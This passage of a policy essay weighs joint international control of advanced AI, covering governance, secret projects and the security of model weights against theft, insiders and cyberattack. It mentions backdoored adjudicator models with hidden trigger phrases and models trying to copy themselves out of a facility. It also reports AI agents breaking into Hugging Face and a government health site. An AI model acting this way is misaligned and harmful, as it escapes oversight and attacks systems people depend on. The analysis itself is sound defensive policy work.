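Each country would write its rules on its own page of "a giant curated wiki", without negotiating with anyone. The hip would follow American rules in an American patient and Chinese rules in a Chinese one. Where no written law applied, the adjudicator would use *doxa*, a Greek word for a community's shared beliefs, such as that lying is wrong. Mundie and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it basic moral reasoning. He told Friedman that this small experiment showed promise,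 but Friedman reports no results.

Letting each country write its own page of rules avoids the argument about values that would make most negotiations fail. But it leaves open whose page applies when an American agent enters a Chinese server, which is the case the two governments most need to settle. A government could also exempt its own spies and soldiers. And someone has to decide whether a particular email breaks a law against fraud. Mundie would leave that to AI. He told the podcast 3 Takeaways that AI is better than people at reconciling the rules of different societies. But Touchent found that one model's choices about a nuclear strike changed with the language it reasoned in, so a shared AI adjudicator might apply the same rule differently in English and Chinese.

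Trust would be the harder problem. Both countries could inspect the adjudicator's code, but inspecting a trained model doesn't reliably reveal whether somebody has trained it to give approval whenever it sees a hidden phrase. Each country would also have to confirm that the other's products ran the agreed version, which raises the same difficulties as checking what a rival's chips compute. An adjudicator that looks at one action at a time could also miss a harmful plan made of harmless steps, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model could run it without the adjudicator.

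The proposal is therefore more promising for trade than for arms control. An importing country could test hip implants and cars in its own laboratories and reject those that failed, but neither army is likely to install a referee that its rival helped to build. Friedman acknowledges that the whole idea may be impossible.

### What if one side keeps a secret project?

A secret national project could defeat any of the joint designs. Goldstein and Salib reply that such a project would fall behind, because the joint laboratory would have the best researchers and the most computing power. But a country that cheated would already have the joint model and its own half of the chips for running it, and it could set thousands of copies to work on a better model. Even a small improvement on the joint model would put it ahead.

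This reply doesn't account for whether a failed secret project would be discovered. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, suppose that sharing is worth 40 to each power, as mutual restraint was, and that a secret project that overtakes the joint laboratory is worth 70 to the country running it. If a failed attempt leaves that country 1 worse off and nobody finds out, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success is above about 3%. If every failure is discovered and restarts the race, which is worth 2.5, the chance has to be above 56%. Being the best laboratory lowers the chance that a secret project succeeds, but probably not to 3%, so joint ownership would still need inspectors, chip registries and informants.

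A joint project would make inspectors' work somewhat easier. A country running a serious secret project would want some of the joint project's specialists, and their foreign colleagues might notice when they left. Both MAGIC and Forethought's plan would also ban large training runs outside the joint project, so inspectors who found one would know it was a violation, just as they would have if they had found a nuclear plant not run by the Atomic Development Authority.

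### Who decides when they disagree?

Suppose the joint laboratory finishes a model, and the Americans want six more months of tests while the Chinese want to release it. If the two sides have equal votes, the outcome depends on the rule for ties. If a tie leaves the model unreleased, either government can block a release, and one with a secret project could use that veto to hold the laboratory back. If the model is released after a tie, neither government can get more time for tests unless the other agrees.

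Two versions of the model would remove some disputes, because neither country would need the other's approval for its version's answers about Taiwan. They could still disagree about whether the base model was safe. They could agree on the safety tests before training, when neither knew which of them a failure would hurt, but that would work only for dangers that somebody had foreseen.

Intelsat handled deadlock by relaxing its voting rules. If members couldn't agree on certain important decisions within 60 days, the votes needed in addition to the United States' own fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. European members could then delay a decision but not block it forever. In practice most decisions were unanimous. But this worked because the United States had a majority and the other members accepted it, which China would not. Two equal partners would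 have to either give each other a veto or create an executive that can overrule both. Moscow rejected parts of the Baruch Plan, including its attempt to abolish the veto on punishment.

### Too much power in one place

A joint project might be more dangerous if it succeeded than if it failed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if progress then sped up enough. Whoever controlled the project might never have to give up control.

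Forethought replies that somebody may end up with this power anyway, and that several democracies are safer than one government or company. Each member would fear domination by the others and would insist on checks, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person. This is a good argument for preferring a joint project to one run by the United States alone. It is a weaker argument for preferring one to well-regulated private companies, which at least compete with one another. Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main hesitations about its plan.

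The checks would also have to keep working if the project succeeded. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat in 1973, but MacAskill and Hadshar note that it had expected its technological lead to shrink. If AGI made the United States stronger each year, it would have less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate. Kill switches might give the other founders some leverage, but Forethought doesn't say whether one founder could use its switch alone. Any of nine leaders could then shut down the project in a quarrel over something else, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown meant to restrain it.

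Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would spread power between two countries, which protects each from the other but does less for everyone else. India and Brazil would face two states with the best AI in the world and would have no vote in either. Chinese citizens would live under a government with its own version of the model, adapted to its political needs, and Americans would have to rely on the courts and Congress to restrain their government. Goldstein and Salib argue that sharing preserves the balance of power between the two governments, but they don't discuss the balance between each government and its people.

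## Would joint control make advanced AI more secure against cyber attack?

Joint control would leave fewer sites to defend, but it would bring rivals' employees inside them. An attacker may want to steal a model's weights, tamper with the model or shut it down. A joint project's ability to resist such attacks better than today's companies would depend mainly on the quality of its defences, and no laboratory has yet shown that it can keep out a determined major power. Joint control might also affect attacks on others, since criminals and states already use AI to break into computers. Sharing warnings looks more useful against those attacks than sharing a model.

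### How well companies guard their models

Specialists usually describe the protection of model weights on a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report, which draws on interviews with about 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

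| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a record of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tighter access, approval by several people for sensitive steps, two independent layers of defence |
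| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data is meant to slow theft, since the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. If hardware let out only 100 kilobytes a second, about 30 pages of text, a thief would need more than seven months to copy a two-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful, while others thought they would not stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

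RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale, where some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

Laboratories don't publish full details of their security, so outsiders have to estimate their levels. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, guessed in the talk *Security* that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts them broadly at SL3. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gives lower estimates, with OpenAI slightly above SL2 and Google DeepMind at SL2, as the company itself claims.

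The best available estimates put the industry below SL4, the level at which protection against intelligence agencies begins. Anthropic's published standard is consistent with these estimates. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, employees and states that use broad, untargeted methods, but not by a state that designs a new attack for one target.

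The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because many security officials told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. In 2023 somebody also leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had given researchers access to them.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the top security level, SL5, which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft would cut the research network off from the outside world and keep each store of weights in a single building. They want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A joint project that opened before then would collect the most valuable models in one place before anyone knew how to protect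 them from such an attacker.

### One site or five

Suppose that each of the five leading American developers has a 5% chance, an invented figure, of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one theft. Replacing the five with a joint site would reduce the risk of theft only if the site's own risk were below 23%.

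That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the attackers would move to the joint site too. Suppose each company's 5% risk comes from a different team of hackers. If all five teams targeted the joint site and each still had a 5% chance of success, its risk would also be 23%, so merging the projects would not have reduced the risk. The joint site becomes safer if its defences lower each team's chance or if some teams stop trying. If two of the teams worked for governments that no longer needed to steal because they had joined the project, the risk would fall to 14%.

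A theft from the joint site might also do more harm. When thieves take one company's model, the other companies can still defend their customers with models of about the same strength. Thieves who took the joint model would have the best AI in the world. The five separate companies together suffer an average of 0.25 thefts a year, so if losing the joint model were three times as harmful as losing one company's, joint control would reduce the expected harm only if the joint site's annual risk of theft were below about 8%.

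The 23% figure is also correct only if the thefts are independent, meaning that a theft at one company doesn't make a theft at another more likely. But companies use many of the same chips, programs and cloud services. If 2 percentage points of each company's 5% came from a shared weakness that would expose all five at once, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 16%, and a joint site would have to be more secure to improve on that. However, all five companies would lose their weights together about once in 50 years.

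Improving security would achieve more than reducing the number of sites. If each of the five companies cut its risk to 1%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 5% without any treaty. IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal by members of the RAND team for a national effort to reach SL5.

Supporters of joint control can answer that a joint project could afford better security. Eight layers of defence and an isolated network are expensive, and a project with one site would pay for them only once. Governments could also share what they know about foreign hackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies lack access to classified warnings.

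This argument is strongest for a project among allies. Five of Forethought's nine proposed founders, including the United States and Britain, already share intelligence closely. An American agency would be much less willing to tell Chinese colleagues which attacks it can detect, because Chinese attackers are among those it watches most closely. The two governments could more easily share information about criminals and terrorists, as long as neither was using those criminals itself.

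A single site would also be a single point of failure. Thiergart warned in a 2025 talk that if AI systems were doing much of the research on their successors, even a brief act of sabotage might put a country permanently behind. Members of a joint project would have less reason to attack it, but outsiders would have more. A backup site would reduce the damage from an attack but would give thieves a second target.

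### Rivals on the staff

Two advantages claimed for joint control, less reason to steal the model and fewer sites to defend, are hard to combine. If every member gets a copy of the model, no member needs to steal it, but each copy needs its own defences. Keeping the weights at one site leaves only one place to defend, but any member that wants sole command of the model still has a reason to take it.

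Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would give each country its own version of the AI. Suppose that thieves had a 2% chance a year of stealing the better-guarded version and a 10% chance of stealing the other. The chance of losing at least one would be about 12%. Perfect security for the better-guarded version would only reduce this to 10%, so each government would depend on the other's security. RAND makes a similar point that a less secure extra copy can undo a single organisation's otherwise thorough protection.

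MAGIC would keep the weights at one site, where insiders would be the main worry. RAND's experts broadly agreed that employees pose a serious threat, and some wanted the number of people with access reduced to the low tens. If 50 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance a year of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5%. If 25 of them come from a rival country whose government might use orders or threats to make them help, and this raises their individual risk to 1%, the overall chance rises to about 24%.

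The danger in this example is a government's power over its citizens. Nationality is a poor guide to anyone's loyalty. American laboratories already rely on many foreign researchers, and Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues are unsure whether companies can vet staff well enough without the government. A joint project would also have to decide whose vetting to trust. Each government would want to investigate the other's candidates, but details of a researcher's debts and family troubles would be very useful to a spy.

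The host country would be better placed than any other to take the model weights. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect where the local intelligence services are willing to operate against organisations on their own soil. A neutral host such as Singapore would reduce this problem, but its police and army would still be closer to the facility than any other country's.

American and Chinese staff would both want to stop a model from escaping, and might cooperate well on this even if they distrusted each other. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, and many defences against spies would also help contain it.

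### Knowledge that also helps attackers

Joint control would protect model weights better than it would protect the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identify 44 ways a laboratory's methods can leak. Somebody can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or a few lines of code, so limits on outgoing data are little help. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each researcher knows only the parts of the work they need.

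A joint laboratory would be meant to bring the best researchers from both countries together. The members might accept that they would learn from each other, but outsiders would have more people to bribe, and a country that left the project would take its researchers' knowledge with it. Limiting each researcher's access to parts of the project could keep some of that knowledge separate, but it would also slow the research and increase suspicion that one side was hiding something.

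*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. A joint project could look for flaws in software that both the United States and China use, and warn both countries at the same time. This is an advantage because a power grid in Sichuan and a hospital in Ohio may run some of the same programs.

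Until somebody fixes a flaw, however, attackers can also use the warning to find it. Suppose a joint laboratory found 100 serious flaws and engineers repaired half of the remaining ones each month. After three months about a dozen would still be open, and both governments' hackers would have had the list from the beginning. They could use it against each other or against countries outside the project.

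Finding flaws faster also helps only those who install the fixes. RAND cites automated scans that found known weaknesses or other security problems in about 40% of websites. Their owners would gain more from overdue maintenance than from earlier warnings.

### What happened in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about attacks carried out with AI than about the theft of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that a model could complete hacking tasks that normally require ten years of experience. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could get through the institute's most advanced cyber test, although a real target, unlike a test, has defenders who respond.

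The institute's 2025 report also cited estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Epoch AI later put the average lag at four months, the low end of that range. If the lag stays this short, a joint project could keep its abilities secret for long only if its members also stopped their companies from publishing the weights of comparable models. Restricting publication would matter at least as much as security at the joint site.

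OpenAI's own agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion into an Australian government health website, so stronger protection against foreign spies would not have prevented either. A joint laboratory could have the same kind of accident. But if one of its agents entered a Chinese hospital's network, the laboratory's Chinese staff could examine its records themselves and would be less likely to suspect an American attack.

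*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company released the model to a limited set of users. Reaching a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but the incident shows how a partner can weaken an organisation's security. A project with several member states and their suppliers would have many more partners.

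In June, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable temporarily. Foreign organisations that used the models to check their own software had to manage without them. Joint control could protect member countries from suddenly losing access, provided that the agreement guaranteed it and the host complied. For American allies, this is probably a better reason to want joint control than the hope of preventing theft.

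Distillation lets competitors learn from a model's outputs without breaking in. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, accused Chinese companies of it in February. Members of a joint project would not need to distil the model if they had their own copies. Companies outside the project still would, and they could do so wherever the project sold access.

The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, shows how little is known soon after an incident. The department detected an attempt to get into its systems on the night of 26 November and took a range of services offline, some of which were still down two days later. It found no evidence that personal details had been compromised, and payments continued, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*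 (2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that the department would not penalise people who missed appointments because of the disruption.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. The government had not finished its investigation when he spoke, and it has not named the attackers or the tools. The case therefore supports the claim that AI helps attackers, but it does not yet support blaming a particular country or model.

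Burnham said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may be because organisations now look for signs of AI that they would previously have missed. The NCSC also found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary hackers couldn't. Such attackers don't need a stolen frontier model, so securing the best models would do little to stop them.

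### Is an American lead the best defence?

Bessent proposes nearly the opposite of joint control. According to AsiaOne, he said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

There is a good argument that joint control would weaken security. With a lead of six to nine months, American companies can use their models to find and fix flaws before most Chinese models can find them. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that recent gains follow long-term trends. If so, defenders can roughly predict how long they have. A joint project that gave China an equal model would end this head start immediately.

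But a lead protects only the people who can use the better model and who act on what it finds. The attacks reported to the NCSC exploited weaknesses that defenders could already have fixed. Bessent's argument also leaves out accidents with American models, which broke into Hugging Face without Chinese involvement. And a lead would not last long if somebody stole the weights. Companies at around SL3 can't be confident of stopping a Chinese intelligence agency from doing so, so Bessent's strategy needs better security just as much as a joint project does.

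Bessent himself takes the shared danger seriously. Singer reports that Bessent urged American banks to prepare for large-scale attacks with AI. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, goes further in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026). She wants America to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. These aims are compatible if the two countries cooperate on defence and each keeps its best models to itself.

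### A common enemy

Mundie and Friedman argue that the United States and China should work together against the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. Friedman made the case before the Beijing summit in a column that Infobae ran in Spanish as *Estados Unidos y China tienen un enemigo común* (2026). Mundie says the two countries have planted malicious software in each other's infrastructure for years. Each knew that if it switched off the other's lights, the other could do the same, which created a form of mutual assured destruction.

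AI that can carry out attacks by itself might give similar capabilities to groups that have no power grid to lose. In *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (Oman Observer, 2026), Friedman imagines "two guys in a cave with a laptop", a satellite link and the latest models attacking any country's critical infrastructure. Mundie concludes that the two countries that first produced such systems should control their distribution and build defences for everyone. Friedman would include seven companies in the work, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

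Each country has a practical reason to care about the other's defences. The scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang warn that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic (cited in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). American factories and shops would soon run short of parts and goods.

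The comparison with Nixon and Mao, who cooperated against the Soviet Union, is less convincing. Neither leader controlled the Soviet Union in 1972, whereas the American and Chinese governments both employ hackers today. If one of them reports a software flaw to protect its hospitals, its own spies can no longer use that flaw. The NCSC's evidence also suggests that AI has so far made attacks more frequent without giving amateurs the power to cripple a country. That could change quickly, and a government that waits for proof may have little time to prepare.

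Controlling distribution would also be difficult for China, whose companies publish most of their best models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because a malicious user can choose the developer with the poorest safeguards. By that logic, an agreement on minimum safeguards would have to include every developer with a sufficiently capable model, but those developers would not have to merge or show each other their weights.

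The idea has little visible support among recent officials. NonZero Newsletter describes a podcast in which two former Biden officials, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, discussed the implications of Mythos. Neither mentioned an international agreement on AI cyberweapons.

### Sharing less than a model

Several arrangements could give rivals some joint protection without full joint control. One is to split the key that unlocks the weights among several holders. In a simple version, the key is the height where a secret straight line crosses the left edge of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the edge at any height. Forethought's plan, which requires six of nine founders to unlock the weights, could use a curve that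 takes six points to draw.

Splitting a key makes theft much harder. If a thief had a 10% chance of obtaining each founder's part, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining at least six would be less than one in 15,000. With two holders whose parts were both required, the chance would be 1%. But either holder could block everyone's access. If each had a 5% chance of losing or withholding its part, the owners would have about a 10% chance of being locked out of their model.

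A split key mainly protects weights in storage. While a model is running, their security depends on the chips, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues point out that the protections on commercial AI chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. The host of a joint data centre would have the access needed for such an attack. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders what the field most needs. Hardware protection for models in use ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that could profit from these priorities, but the ranking still suggests that the problem isn't solved.

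A joint project could also require several parties to approve any access to the weights. The SL5 draft calls for two people to authorise critical operations. In a joint project, the two should come from different countries, because one government could order two of its own employees to cooperate. In the earlier example with 50 insiders, the chance that each side had at least one thief would be about 0.5%, compared with 24% if any one person could steal the weights alone.

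That figure is too optimistic if one approver can fool the other. An engineer might approve a large update without noticing a few harmful lines, and people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. The rule would also slow emergency repairs. Still, it deals directly with the problem of rival insiders, and a company could introduce it now without any foreign partner.

Equipment can follow the same principle. The SL5 draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every connection between buildings, so that a weakness in one doesn't expose the data. A joint project could buy one from the United States and one from China. An intelligence agency with a secret way into its own country's device would still have to defeat the other country's.

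Governments could also share defensive findings without sharing model weights. They could tell each other about flaws in common software, working fixes and signs of an attack under way. Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They had in mind sharing among laboratories, industry and governments rather than between rival powers. But much of the information would be equally useful across borders, and sending it wouldn't require a joint site or foreign staff.

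To limit misuse, a laboratory could first tell whoever maintains the faulty program and inform both governments only when a repair was ready. Neither government's hackers would then get an early list of flaws. But operators of power grids and hospitals would also wait longer for a warning. An immediate warning would make more sense for a flaw that attackers were already using.

Each government would probably keep some software flaws secret for its own spies to use, and the other couldn't check. A promise by both to report any serious flaw they found in software for hospitals, water systems or payments between banks might work better than a general promise. Even if one side reported only half the flaws it knew about, the other could fix those without having to reveal its own models to learn about them.
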